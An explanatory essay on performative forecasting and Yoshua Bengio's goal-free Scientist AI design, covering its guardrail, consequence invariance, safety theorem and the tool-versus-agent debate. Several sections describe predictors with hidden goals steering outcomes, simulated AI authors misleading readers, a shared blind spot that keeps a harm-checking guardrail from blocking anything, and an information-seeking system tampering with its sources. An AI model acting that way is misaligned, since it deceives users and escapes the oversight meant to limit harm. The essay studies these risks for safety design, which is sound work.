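A forecast with a low R² can still be useful. Suppose half of all families have a 2% chance of eviction and the other half have a 10% chance, and a perfect model assigns each family its correct risk. Its R² would be only about 0.03, because most high-risk families still aren't evicted. But a housing charity with limited money would gain a lot from knowing which families are five times as likely to be evicted.

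Totals are often easier to predict than individual cases. If evictions were independent, about 600 of 10,000 such families would be evicted, give or take 24. But a recession would affect all the families at once and make the estimate wrong, so predicting totals depends mostly on predicting shared shocks.

It isn't clear how close today's forecasters are to the limit of how well world events can be predicted. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models of sports results and box-office revenue by only 3% to 6%. That could mean that little predictable structure is left, but sports leagues try to keep their matches uncertain, so the result may not carry over to world events. The post gives a probability of about 70% that AI will forecast far better than the best humans.

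A model can be universal in the working sense even where outcomes are hard to predict. If specialists do little better than a four-variable regression, a model can easily match them, though it would be less useful than the word "universal" suggests.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Suppose a widely trusted model publishes a probability p that a certain bank will fail this month. Depositors read it, and the higher the number, the more of them withdraw their money. The real chance of failure is then

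f(p) = 0.05 + 0.9p

A forecast is *self-consistent* if it is still right after people have reacted to it, so that p = f(p). Here that means 0.1p = 0.05, or p = 0.5:

| Published forecast | Real chance of failure | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 0.05 |
| 20% | 23% | 0.18 |
| 50% | 50% | 0.25 |
| 80% | 77% | 0.18 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.05 |

The only accurate forecast gives the bank a 50% chance of failing, although a falsely reassuring forecast would have left that chance at 5%. The accurate forecast also has the worst expected score, because an event with a 50% chance is the hardest to predict. If a model learned to get the best score, it would do equally well by publishing 0% or 100%, and the bank's survival would probably depend on which it published.

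Juan Perdomo and colleagues (2020) study this kind of problem in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model *stable* if retraining it on the outcomes that follow its predictions wouldn't change it, and *optimal* if no other model would score better once people have reacted. In the bank example, the stable forecast is 50%, and the optimal ones are 0% and 100%. They prove that repeated retraining settles on a stable model if people's reaction is weak enough. The reaction in the bank example is just weak enough, because each change in the forecast moves the real chance by only 90% as much. A developer who first published 5% and kept correcting it would be within one percentage point of 50% after 37 rounds, but the corrections would have raised the bank's risk.

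Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. Suppose another bank has an 80% chance of failing unless regulators step in, which would cut the chance to 10%, and they will step in only if the published forecast is above 50%. Any forecast above 50% is then too high, because the real chance falls to 10%, and any forecast of 50% or less is too low, because the real chance stays at 80%. This has the same form as Wolpert's trick question, but a cautious regulator is enough to cause the problem.

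In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani worked out when publishing a forecast must make it wrong. They assumed that someone could make a correct private forecast and asked whether a correct public one must also exist. They showed that it must if the outcome stays within limits and responds continuously to the forecast. As the published forecast p rises from 0 to 1, the real chance starts at or above p and ends at or below it, so an unbroken curve has to meet the line where the two are equal. The second bank's curve jumps over that line at 50%.

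A more gradual policy would make an accurate forecast possible again. If the probability that regulators step in rose steadily from zero at p = 0.4 to certainty at p = 0.6, publishing about 49% would be right. But retraining wouldn't find that number, because each correction would overshoot it by three and a half times the previous error. The model would have to account in advance for how regulators respond to its forecast.

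More than one forecast can also be accurate. If depositors ignore any forecast chance of bank failure up to 20% and panic at anything higher, then 5% and 95% might each be accurate if published. Accuracy gives no reason to prefer either, so whoever chooses the forecast also determines what happens to the bank.

A widely used model of society is therefore part of the society it models. Even with its own weights and no goals, it could change events more than most agents do. In Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future*, Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says that clients use its forecasts in trading decisions and that it is "probably already having a small impact" on markets.

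### Conditional and private forecasts

This problem isn't serious for most forecasts. If a song's chance of reaching number one is 0.30 + 0.02p, where p is the published forecast, the accurate forecast is 30.6%, and publishing it hardly changes the song's chance.

Where publication does affect the outcome, the model can make its forecast conditional on what people do. For the second bank, the published forecast could be "80% if regulators stay out, 10% if they step in". Both numbers stay accurate whatever the regulators decide, as long as the announcement has no other effect. A world model is supposed to provide conditional forecasts like this, which leave the choice of action to somebody else. For the first bank, the relevant action is publishing the forecast, so the model's output could be the whole formula, 0.05 + 0.9p, shared privately with the central bank.

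This is the best reply for the stand-alone view, but conditional forecasts are harder to make than ordinary ones. Astral Codex Ten reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year ago, and experts think they are still behind the best humans. A conditional forecast can also mislead in the same way as the film of the workshop fan. Regulators usually step in at weak banks, so banks may fail more often after an intervention even if interventions help. The institute is now testing AI on Freeciv, a strategy game, where researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what difference it makes.

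Keeping forecasts private also works, but only while few people act on them. If a thousand investment funds each privately ask the same model about a bank and then sell the bank's shares, the effect is much the same as if the forecast had been published. Secrecy also gives a large advantage to whoever can see the forecasts.

In each case, somebody has to decide what to publish and to whom, and that decision needs goals even if the model has none. People can keep the decision for themselves only if training hasn't rewarded the model for steering events. Training would do this if, for example, developers scored the first bank's forecasts after depositors had reacted. The next section covers consequence invariance, the property of a training process that gives no such reward.

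## Whether a powerful predictor can be kept free of goals

Scientist AI is the most developed plan for training a predictor without rewarding it for steering events. Its lead designer, Yoshua Bengio, founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to build it. The system would estimate the probability of any statement about the world and do nothing else. If it worked, it would be a nearly ideal example for the stand-alone view, since it would pass all four tests of separateness.

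### The 2025 design

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, divide the system into two parts. One part, which they call the world model, generates theories of cause and effect and gives each a weight. As in Solomonoff's method, short theories start with more weight, and theories that fit the data gain weight. The other part, the *inference machine*, is a neural network that takes a question and a possible answer, and outputs a probability for that answer. Ideally, the probability is an average over all the theories:

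P(answer | question, data) = Σ P(theory | data) × P(answer | question, theory)

Statisticians call this a *Bayesian posterior*, meaning the probability that remains after you take the data into account.

The averaging matters when several theories fit. In the workshop, the dust theory and the heat theory explained the film equally well. If they are also equally long, each has a weight of one half, so the chance of a jam after a worker disconnects the fan is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 50% = 35%. An ordinary network could learn only the dust theory and output 20%, with no indication that the prediction is uncertain.

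Bengio and colleagues separate the theories from the inference machine because describing how something works often takes far less information than answering questions about it. For example, the rules of Go fit on a page, but playing well takes a large network. Developers can also use the theories to generate as many practice questions as they have the computing power to run, so adding computing power could keep improving the inference machine even without more real data.

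"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" (Bengio et al., 2025) argues that an AI needs intelligence, goals and a range of possible actions before anyone could lose control of it. The paper's proposed system, Scientist AI, would have no goals, and its only action would be to output a probability. It would also keep no memory between questions, which would make a long-term plan hard to pursue.

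### Telling claims apart from facts

A language model learns to predict what people write, including their mistakes, lies and schemes. To deal with this, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, propose using software to rewrite every document before training as statements that are certainly true. Direct measurements, proved theorems and the outputs of computer programs would go in as facts, and nearly everything else as a record that somebody said it. For example, the claim that the Earth constantly accelerates upward would become a record that the Flat Earth Society's FAQ stated this in 2025.

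Most of the data would then describe claims, but users want to know what is true. Training therefore requires the predictor to explain each record, and "X is true" must be a possible explanation for "someone claimed X".

Suppose somebody writes that carts never block the short corridor, and the predictor starts with a 20% probability that this is true. The building manager, who wants a good report, would write it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false. A visitor with nothing to gain would write it 90% of the time if it were true and 5% if it were false. The probability that carts never block the corridor becomes:

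- after the manager's claim, 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.48) = 27%
- after the visitor's claim, 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.04) = 82%

The predictor learns from both people without imitating either, so a user can ask for the probability of X rather than what a person would say about X.

For harder questions, a second network called the *Explainer* proposes sets of statements that might help, such as the steps of a proof. The predictor gives each statement a probability, and the system averages its answers over several sets. The statements resemble the written reasoning of today's language models, except that each has a probability and training penalizes statements that are inconsistent with each other. People can read the statements to check the answer.

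The training objective reaches its minimum only when every answer equals the Bayesian posterior. Bengio and colleagues call such answers "honest", meaning they depend only on the data and the starting weights, though they can still be wrong.

Even a well-trained predictor might not report everything it has learned. Getting a model to do so is known as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) argued that incomplete reporting is acceptable for safety as long as the predictor's confident answers are reliable. Most questions about future harm have no certain answer, so Bengio would instead ask whether the posterior probability of harm lies between, say, 0.90 and 0.95. That question has a definite answer, which the predictor could work out with enough computing power.

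### Consequence invariance

*Consequence invariance* means that training never rewards a predictor for what its answers bring about. Developers can still train it to predict the effects of an action, including the effects of publishing its own forecasts. But the condition rules out rewarding it for answers that users like, or picking the saved version that proves most accurate after release. If developers later observe what its answers led to, they can add those observations to the data for a new training run.

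A company could easily break the rule against choosing among versions by accident. If it kept whichever version its customers preferred, it would be selecting for effects on customers, even if each training run followed the rules.

Bengio and colleagues give a mathematical version based on symmetry. If two futures are equally likely and differ only in their labels, training must treat them alike. Their example is a number that starts at zero and moves up or down by one at each step. The chance that it moves up equals the forecast the predictor publishes, as long as that forecast is between 25% and 75%. Every forecast in this range is accurate, so a predictor with a hidden goal could steer the number to +5 by publishing 75% whenever it is below 5 and 25% whenever it is above.

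Swapping "up" and "down" tests for this. If a predictor without a preferred direction publishes a 75% chance of "up" at +3, it must publish a 75% chance of "down" at −3. The predictor steering toward +5 fails the test because it publishes a 75% chance of "up" at both +3 and −3.

A predictor that steers the number toward zero would pass the symmetry requirement, because zero is its own mirror image. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They also say that the requirement is hard to check from outside, and that they haven't fully worked out how it relates to the plain rule against rewarding consequences.

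### The guardrail

A *guardrail* decides whether to release each answer. The designers specify a harm, and the predictor estimates its probability if the system releases the answer and if it withholds it. The guardrail compares the two on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)):

excess = logit P(harm | release) − logit P(harm | withhold)

If the excess reaches a threshold α, the system gives no answer. With α set to 0.5 for illustration:

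| Chance of harm if withheld | Chance of harm if released | Excess log-odds | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 1.10 | Withhold |
| 1% | 3% | 1.12 | Withhold |
| 30% | 40% | 0.44 | Release |

The rule strictly limits how much a small risk can be multiplied, but it is lenient when the risk is already high. In the last row, it allows an answer to raise the risk of harm by ten percentage points. Designers who care about such cases would need a lower threshold. The rule also relies on silence being safe, which it may not be when a doctor needs an answer in an emergency.

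Small risks can add up too. If ten answers each raise the log-odds of the same harm by 0.4, all ten pass the guardrail, but together they raise the harm's probability from 1% to about 36%. Bengio and colleagues therefore have to assume that the guardrail would keep the total risk acceptable if the predictor were ideal, and they leave each system's designers to justify that assumption.

### The safety theorem

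Neural network training starts from random weights and involves further randomness, so the same procedure could produce many different predictors. The theorem gives an upper bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous one. A predictor counts as dangerous if its answers, after passing through the guardrail, raise the log-odds of the specified harm by more than a set limit compared with giving no answers.

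Bengio and colleagues sort predictors into bands by their *loss*, which measures how far their answers are from the ideal posterior. Let R be the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band before training. Let C be the most that training can multiply that share within a band. Then, at every step of training:

chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

If R were one in a trillion and C were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a billion. If C were a trillion instead, the bound would be 100%, so it wouldn't limit the chance at all.

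The proof takes only a few lines, but showing that C and R are small is difficult. Bengio and colleagues argue that C is small because a consequence-invariant training process contains no signal that points toward harm. But training could still favour dangerous predictors if they happened to share some feature that it rewards. R is hard to measure at low loss, where it matters most, because a randomly initialized network almost never has a low loss.

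They also assume that nobody has chosen the starting weights of the theories or the data to produce a harmful result. And they exclude several risks:

- honest mistakes due to too little data or computing power
- people who deliberately misuse accurate answers
- questions that attackers have designed to fool the predictor
- agents that somebody builds around the predictor
- several predictors that interact

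The theorem measures danger by the ideal posterior rather than by actual outcomes. For example, a predictor that recommends a toxic chemical doesn't count as dangerous if the data contain no evidence that the chemical is toxic.

### Ten thousand errors, or one

The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated errors. Bengio and colleagues imagine using Scientist AI to check a chatbot's replies, where the harm is severe damage to the mental health of 100 users. Suppose the guardrail would have to approve 100 dangerous replies to each user, or 10,000 in all. If 1% of the predictors in a loss band make any given error, and the errors are independent, the share that make all of them is

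0.01^10,000 = 10^(−20,000)

In the talk, Bengio used Go as a simpler example. If only one move in 100 is good enough, a player who moves at random has a chance of 0.01^100, or 10^(−200), of making 100 good moves in a row.

However, errors often have a common cause. Suppose one predictor in 1,000 has learned that flattery is harmless, and the chatbot does its damage through flattery. That predictor would approve all 10,000 replies. Even if every other predictor errs independently, the share that make every error jumps:

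| | Independent errors | One predictor in 1,000 has the blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| Share that make any given error | 1% | 1% |
| Share that make all 10,000 errors | 10^(−20,000) | 0.1% |

Neural networks are likely to make shared errors because they use the same internal features to answer many different questions. Under the guardrail's formula, even one simple defect could keep it from ever blocking anything. If the predictor ignored the chatbot's replies, it would estimate the same harm with and without each reply, so the excess harm would always be zero.

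Bengio and colleagues present the calculation only as an illustration. Their theorem doesn't assume independence, since R is the true share of dangerous predictors, whatever the cause of their errors. They recognize that the sparsity argument weakens if predictors can vary in harmful ways without raising their loss much. Their main defence is that training must include plenty of questions about harm, so a broad blind spot would raise the loss considerably. This is a good reason to expect a well-trained predictor to notice flattery, but a weaker reason to expect R to be tiny, because R is the maximum over all the bands, including those with high loss.

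They suggest testing their claim that R is small by training many predictors, grouping them by loss, and searching each group for dangerous ones. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't confirm it, because a search can't rule out dangerous predictors as rare as one in a billion.

### What LawZero has built so far

The 2026 paper reports no experiments. It gives requirements for the software that separates claims from facts, but does not include a working version. In 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had used the proposed training methods only for short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than those in leading AI systems.

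LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the theorem as a formal case that rests on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. Later that month, LawZero (2026) announced that it would use computing resources donated by Nvidia to train and evaluate the main components at scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* reports that LawZero had $40 million in initial funding and plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027.

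Those products will probably differ from the system in the theorem. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that the immediate goal is a guardrail to attach to existing models, and that a new model may come later. The theorem's predictor must not start from an existing language model, because such a model has already learned to imitate people. A successful guardrail in 2027 would be evidence that the training methods are useful, but the safety theorem wouldn't apply to it.

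### Choosing experiments without an agent

One could object that a system without goals can't choose experiments, and so could never learn as much as an agent. Scientists choose experiments as well as analysing data, because observation alone often can't separate cause from correlation.

Bengio and colleagues reply that you can choose an experiment by calculating how much it should reduce your uncertainty. In the workshop, where dust and heat start out equally likely to be the cause of the jams, the calculation gives:

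| Experiment | Chance of a jam if dust is the cause | Chance of a jam if heat is the cause | Expected information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watch another hour with the fan on | 80% | 80% | 0 bits |
| Unplug the fan for an hour chosen at random | 20% | 50% | 0.07 bits |
| Unplug the fan for an hour when the room is hot | 20% | 80% | 0.28 bits |

One can work out from probabilities alone that the best choice is to unplug the fan when the room is hot. In the 2025 design, one network learns to estimate the expected information from simulated experiments, and another proposes real experiments that score well. People run these experiments, and the results go into the data.

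This answers the claim that a predictor without goals can't guide research, but it doesn't show that such a predictor would learn as fast as an agent. Automating the whole cycle would create something close to an agent whose goal is to gain information, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it might try to tamper with its sources. The 2026 safety argument also doesn't apply if the predictor trains on feedback from its own interactions with the world. Keeping people or separate software in charge of the experiments, and retraining the predictor later, would avoid this but would take longer.

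### Forecasts for a world without the forecaster

In 2025, Bengio and colleagues suggested asking the predictor what would happen if its answer had no effect, for instance because someone deleted the answer immediately. This removes any reason to steer events, but it also makes the forecast wrong for a world where people read it.

The predictor would give the first bank in the previous section a 5% chance of failure, and publishing that figure would raise the real chance to 9.5%. The error would be much larger if the forecast caused a panic.

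The 2026 design handles this better. The predictor treats publication as an intervention and estimates the effects of each forecast its owner might publish. Separate software, with rules people can inspect, then looks for a self-consistent forecast, which for this bank is 50%. If there are several, the software can choose the one that leads to the least harm, or if there are none, the forecast with the smallest error.

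So the predictor doesn't have to ignore its own influence, and the objection applies only to the earlier proposal. But someone still has to write the software's rules, which determine whether depositors see the 50% forecast.

### When a classifier of chess moves becomes a player

The 2025 paper contrasts a chess program, which prefers winning to losing, with a classifier, which only assigns labels. But if you train a classifier to estimate each move's chance of winning, then connect it to a board that automatically plays the highest-rated move, it plays chess, although nothing inside the network has changed. If labelling an output a "move" is enough to create an agent, the distinction between predictors and agents may seem empty.

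A classifier still differs from a network that is trying to win in what determines its outputs. Suppose you rewire the board to play the *lowest*-rated move. The classifier gives every move the same rating as before, so the program starts losing. A network that was trying to win would reverse its ratings so that the program kept winning. The classifier's ratings depend on the position, and the wiring alone determines whether the program plays to win or to lose.

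Bengio and colleagues accept that a system can be an agent even if the predictor inside it isn't. In 2025, they warned that a user could create such a system by repeatedly asking the predictor what an agent would do to reach a goal and carrying out the answers. The objection therefore shows how easily people could misuse Scientist AI, but not that it would have goals of its own.

In practice, the line between predictors and agents may still be blurry. A classifier that rates moves as "good" has learned someone's standard for a good move. A network trained to give ratings that a chess coach approves of is closer to an agent than one trained only on the results of finished games. It's more accurate to say that training makes a system more or less likely to pursue goals than to label every system either a predictor or an agent.

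### Predicting agents without becoming one

A universal predictor has to predict people, companies and other AI systems, so it has to represent their goals. One worry is that a network might start to scheme if it can represent a schemer well enough to predict what the schemer will do.

In the 2022 essay "Simulators", the pseudonymous writer janus argued that a language model is best understood as a simulator, distinct from the characters it simulates in its text. A model can continue a murderer's diary without having the murderer's goals, just as the laws of physics govern a murderer's behaviour without having those goals. Bengio makes the same comparison with physics, and the 2026 paper applies it to the posterior, which can include theories about malicious agents without being a malicious agent itself.

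The comparison is sound, but a simulated schemer's words can do harm even if the simulator has no goals. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger and colleagues, 2023) examines this problem. If you ask a predictor to complete a medical paper from 2040, it might estimate a 60% chance that an AI will have written the paper, and a 5% chance that such an AI would be misleading its readers. Then 3% of its completions would be misleading, even though the predictor was working correctly. If you asked for a discovery beyond any human, the share would rise to about 5%, because the author would almost certainly be an AI. Hubinger and colleagues suggest wording requests to make a human author more likely, but this works less well as the requests get more ambitious.

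Scientist AI would handle this better, at least in principle, because you would ask it for the probability that a given drug cures a given disease instead of asking for the paper. A misleading author would be one possible explanation of the evidence. If the data pointed to a malicious agent, that explanation should appear in the Explainer's statements and raise the estimated risk of harm.

This depends on the statements keeping their ordinary meaning. Nobody can directly show a network whether most claims are true, so "the drug is safe" could drift toward meaning "experts would call the drug safe". When an audience member asked Bengio which part of the programme might prove hardest, he named this drift and said that arguments against it couldn't completely rule it out. The 2026 paper suggests testing for it with paraphrases, translations and contradictions. It also concedes that a network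 could hold knowledge that it never puts into words, and uses the sparsity argument to argue that harmful use of that knowledge is unlikely.

### Proved, argued and untested

The parts of the case for Scientist AI have very different levels of support:

| Premise | Status |
|---|---|
| The ideal posterior is consequence-invariant | Proved |
| Training rarely produces a dangerous predictor if C × R is small | Proved |
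| Dangerous predictors are rare at every level of loss | Argued, and open to refutation by experiment |
| Training without a signal about consequences adds few dangerous predictors | Argued, and open to refutation by experiment |
| "X is true" keeps its ordinary meaning when nobody can check X | Argued, with tests proposed |
| Software can reliably separate claims from facts in ordinary text | Awaits experiment |
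| A large network can come close to the posterior on most questions | Awaits experiment |

The last two premises matter most to whether a universal model could exist separately before AGI, because the safety theorem doesn't show that the predictor would predict well. A predictor could have no goals and still predict less accurately than a general agent in most fields. Bengio and colleagues argue that theirs would become accurate with enough data and computing power, but they don't estimate how much of either it would need.

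## Which would come first, and what each view predicts

A predictor like Scientist AI would confirm the stand-alone view only if it became accurate in every important field before anyone built AGI. So the dispute is partly about the model's *lead*, the time from when people can first use a universal world model (in the working sense) that has no goals of its own to when the first AGI exists. A two-week lead would make the stand-alone view technically right, but a finance minister or a safety researcher would probably need a year or more to get much use from the model.

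Which comes first depends on what counts as AGI. In *Sir Demis Hassabis vs Sir Demis Hassabis*, Marcus (2026) quotes a demanding definition that Hassabis gave in January, which requires physical skill and every human cognitive ability, including the ability to invent a theory like general relativity or a new genre of art. Language models still struggle to make a simulated robot load a dishwasher, so requiring physical skill would probably delay AGI and give a separate world model more time to arrive first.

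There are four main outcomes:

| Outcome | What happens | View it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Model first | People use a universal model while agents still fail at much of human work | Stand-alone |
| Agents first | AGI arrives, then people extract a separate model from it or have it build one | Neither, because the knowledge leaves the agent but arrives too late |
| Merged | One system becomes a universal predictor and a general agent at about the same time | Component, unless people could already use it as a predictor with no goals |
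| No universal model | AGI relies on many specialist predictors, and no single model matches them all | Neither |

### Would a universal model already be AGI?

One could argue that "model first" is impossible by definition, because a model that answers any question could do any cognitive work. For example, you could get a proof by asking which proof a great mathematician would write, or a business plan by asking which plan would make the most money.

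This would be true of a model complete in the strict sense. A model complete in the working sense only has to match the best specialists, and no specialist can predict the text of a proof that nobody has found yet. Such a model could therefore pass the test in every field and still be unable to find such a proof.

Judging a candidate is also different from finding one. Suppose a chemist wants a 100-letter strand of DNA that has a particular effect on a cell. A universal model might correctly predict the effect of any given strand, but there are 4^100 possible strands, or about 1.6 × 10^60, so nobody could run the model on all of them.

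The overlap is still large. A model that predicts people well would know how chemists narrow down such a search, and it could do a big share of human cognitive work for anyone who asked the right questions. If you count that as AGI, the two arrive at the same time. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says AGI will hit like ten industrial revolutions*, Hassabis's list of what AGI still needs includes continuous learning, long-term planning, better memory and greater consistency. This suggests keeping the two separate, because a system needs these abilities to finish a long job but needs much less planning and memory to answer one question at a time.

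### How quickly a predictor could become an agent

A world model and a planner together make an agent, so if a separate world model came first, a general agent might soon follow. In April 2026, Bengio described to the podcaster Rob Wiblin how to turn a predictor into an agent. You use the predictor to estimate how likely different actions are to achieve the user's goal while also meeting a safety goal, and those estimates give you a policy.

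Bengio plans to build such an agent once LawZero has its guardrail, because the world is demanding agents. So even in the best-known project to build a predictor without goals, the predictor is meant to lead to an agent. How long it takes to get from one to the other depends on what else is missing.

A user can supply a goal by typing it, but searching for a plan is harder. If a plan has 20 steps with 10 options at each, there are 10^20 possible plans, and a planner that checked a million of them a second would need about three million years. MuZero narrows the search with a network that suggests promising moves. A universal model could also suggest them if you asked it what a skilled person would try next, so search shouldn't cause much delay in fields where skilled people exist.

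Memory, which is on Hassabis's list, may take longer. According to Tom's Guide, today's assistants can lose track of important information during a long task, and they don't automatically update their knowledge when they encounter new information.

The last obstacle is that errors add up. If each step succeeds 99% of the time, and any mistake ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99^100 = 0.37

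| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A predictor that was right 99% of the time would do very well on a test of single predictions, but an agent built on it would fail most 100-step jobs. This is the best reason to expect a universal world model to arrive more than a few weeks before AGI.

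The calculation underestimates how often agents that check their work will succeed. If an agent notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises from 99% to 99.9%, and it completes 90% of 100-step jobs. This only helps with mistakes the agent can undo, such as a bad edit to a file, and not with dropping a plate or emailing the wrong client.

### Simulators that train agents

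Google DeepMind has already turned a broad model into an agent and then trained the agent inside a simulator. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes an agent that plays 3D video games by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. The agent is a small Gemini model trained further, mostly on recordings of people playing.

Without that training, the small Gemini model completed 3.2% of the tasks in ten virtual worlds and the larger Gemini Pro completed 7.0%, even though the researchers worked hard on the prompts. With it, SIMA 2 came close to human players in many of those worlds. It also completed some tasks in 26 of 50 categories in Minecraft, a game that wasn't in its gameplay training. So a broad model doesn't automatically know how to act, but developers can teach it to without starting again.

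The training also lowered SIMA 2's scores relative to the original model, by 8% on a coding test, 15% on competition mathematics and 20% on graduate-level science questions. The SIMA Team considers these losses modest. But a 20% loss in science would be serious for a universal model, which is another reason to keep a copy from before the agent training.

SIMA 2 then practised in worlds generated by Genie 3. Gemini set it tasks, such as finding a lollipop in a candy store, and scored video of each attempt from 0 to 100. SIMA 2 trained on its own scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all tasks in city scenes, often by 25 points or more. It also improved on most tasks in natural landscapes, where it hadn't practised.

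The SIMA Team calls Genie a "universal world model", meaning that it can generate the next state of any kind of environment. However, Genie invents plausible places rather than predicting what happens in real ones.

An agent may learn a lot from a world that is plausible, even if it isn't accurate. But SIMA 2's tasks in Genie mostly involved finding things, and the researchers tested the improved agent only in other Genie worlds, so they haven't shown that what it learned works on a real street. It may also have learned to exploit Genie's mistakes, as Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball-dodging agent exploited mistakes in the world model it trained in.

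Even so, a simulator that is far from universal can already improve agents. Anyone building a universal model would produce many unfinished versions first and could train agents in them for years. This shortens the universal model's lead over AGI and might even reverse the order, with AGI emerging from an unfinished world model. Google DeepMind presents Genie 4 as a step toward AGI.

### The older dispute about tools and agents

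People argued about a similar question long before Genie existed. In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized the Singularity Institute, a group concerned with the dangers of AI, for assuming that AGI would be an agent. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2* reposts this part of his critique.

Karnofsky's example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, shows you the best one and leaves the driving to you. In his account, a tool and an agent both calculate which action would best achieve some aim, but the tool then reports the result while the agent carries out the action. Programmers can almost always separate the calculation from the step that follows, so he expected AGI to work as a tool by default.

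Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had argued that even an AI that only answers questions needs goals, because it has to decide how to think and what information to acquire. Karnofsky answered that a tool can work from the data it has and, if it needs more, can explain what to collect and why, and let people decide.

Yudkowsky replied to Karnofsky later in 2012. He pointed out that most software runs without human approval for each action. A car adjusts its fuel mix automatically, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. He also doubted that people could check a powerful tool's advice. If it recommended a DNA sequence for a protein to cure cancer, they might have to trust that the protein would work.

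AI in 2026 partly supports both Karnofsky and Yudkowsky. Karnofsky was right that prediction and action can be separated, and forecasting companies now sell probabilities, leaving clients to act on them. Language models also count against Yudkowsky's claim about goals, since they learned a great deal about the world just by predicting text. But the largest laboratories are turning the same models into agents, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

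#### Gwern's argument that tools lose

The pseudonymous writer Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, explains why companies would do this. Part of the argument is economic. If a person takes up half the time needed for each trading decision, making the software infinitely fast only doubles the overall speed:

greatest possible speed-up = 1 / (share of time the person takes) = 1 / 0.5 = 2

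A competitor that removes the person has no such limit. Customers also tend to want results more than advice. Gwern's example is that we want to arrive without driving, rather than get good directions from Google Maps. Waymo now sells that service with its driverless taxis, and the economic argument has held up well.

Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools, because an agent can choose which data to gather, how long to think and when to consult outside sources. An agent can always choose to only answer questions, so the best agent should never do worse than the best tool.

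The proof applies to the best possible agent, trained well enough to avoid acting when it won't help. Real training involves trade-offs, as SIMA 2's lower science scores show. Gwern also defines action very broadly, to include a network's attention mechanism, which directs computation to the most relevant parts of the input. A stand-alone model can use attention without having goals about what happens in the world.

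The two views differ over action outside the network, such as running an experiment or searching for news. Here the evidence mostly favours Gwern, since the leading AI forecasters all search for information. The size of the advantage from acting is less clear. Gwern cites work in which experiments that adapted to earlier results were at least 50% more efficient than simple designs. However, a company with a fixed design could make up for that by collecting more data.

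*Tools want to become agents* gives another reason to expect a short lead. Suppose you ask a powerful tool for the best plan that your resources allow. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the best one, so the plan may well be to let it act. A company that followed this plan would have an agent without having set out to build one.

#### Drexler's separate services

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) predicted nearly the opposite. He imagined a growing collection of AI services that each do a bounded task, such as translating a document, designing a machine or developing new services. Together they could do everything an AGI agent could, so combining those abilities in a single agent would add little value. He therefore expected general agents to "follow rather than lead".

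Drexler's best argument for a separate world model is that pooling experience speeds up learning. If a thousand self-driving cars send their data to one development centre, the centre gathers experience a thousand times as fast as a car that learns alone. A world model could learn from a whole fleet of agents in the same way, without being part of any of them. However, Drexler's services would be specialized, so the future he describes fits the "no universal model" outcome at least as well as "model first".

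Companies now sell AI by the task, as Drexler expected. But one general model often does the translating, programming and flight booking, which he hadn't foreseen. Four years after his report, he acknowledged that language models seemed to have made general agents more directly achievable than people had thought. That weakens his case about which would come first, though pooled experience is still a good reason to think a model can learn from agents and remain separate.

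### Agents that help to build their successors

AI systems now help to build better ones. Koray Kavukcuoglu, who became head of Google DeepMind in August 2026, says that this is behind the recent leap in the abilities of Google's models (Mathur, 2026, *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI*). If a universal world model is too difficult for people to build alone, they might need agents to help, so one could argue that agents have to come first.

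The argument is mistaken because agents are not necessarily AGI. If today's agents helped people build a universal world model next year, the model would still come before AGI, and the stand-alone view would be right. AI research assistants can speed up work on either world models or AGI, so which comes first depends on which gets more help.

So far, more money is going to general models that also work as agents than to separate world models. According to Mathur, Alphabet, Google's parent company, expects to spend about $205 billion on AI infrastructure and related projects in 2026, about 200 times the $1.03 billion that AMI Labs raised. LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropists when Wiblin interviewed Bengio, and a full-scale version of its system would cost billions. The real gap is somewhat smaller than these figures suggest, because Alphabet's computers also run simulators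 and weather models.

A small company could still win if its method needed far less computing power. Otherwise, a large laboratory would have to decide to build the separate model. Wiblin suggested that a company losing the current race might gamble on a different method, and Bengio thought this was plausible. Bengio believes the leading companies are too focused on keeping up with each other to try a different method.

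### Hassabis's dates and LeCun's

Hassabis's estimate of when AGI will arrive has moved quickly:

| When he spoke (2026) | Estimate | Years implied |
|---|---|---|
| January | 5 to 10 years | 2031–2036 |
| April | A "very good chance" within 5 years | By 2031 |
| May | 2030, give or take a year | 2029–2031 |
| October | 2 to 3 years | 2028–2029 |

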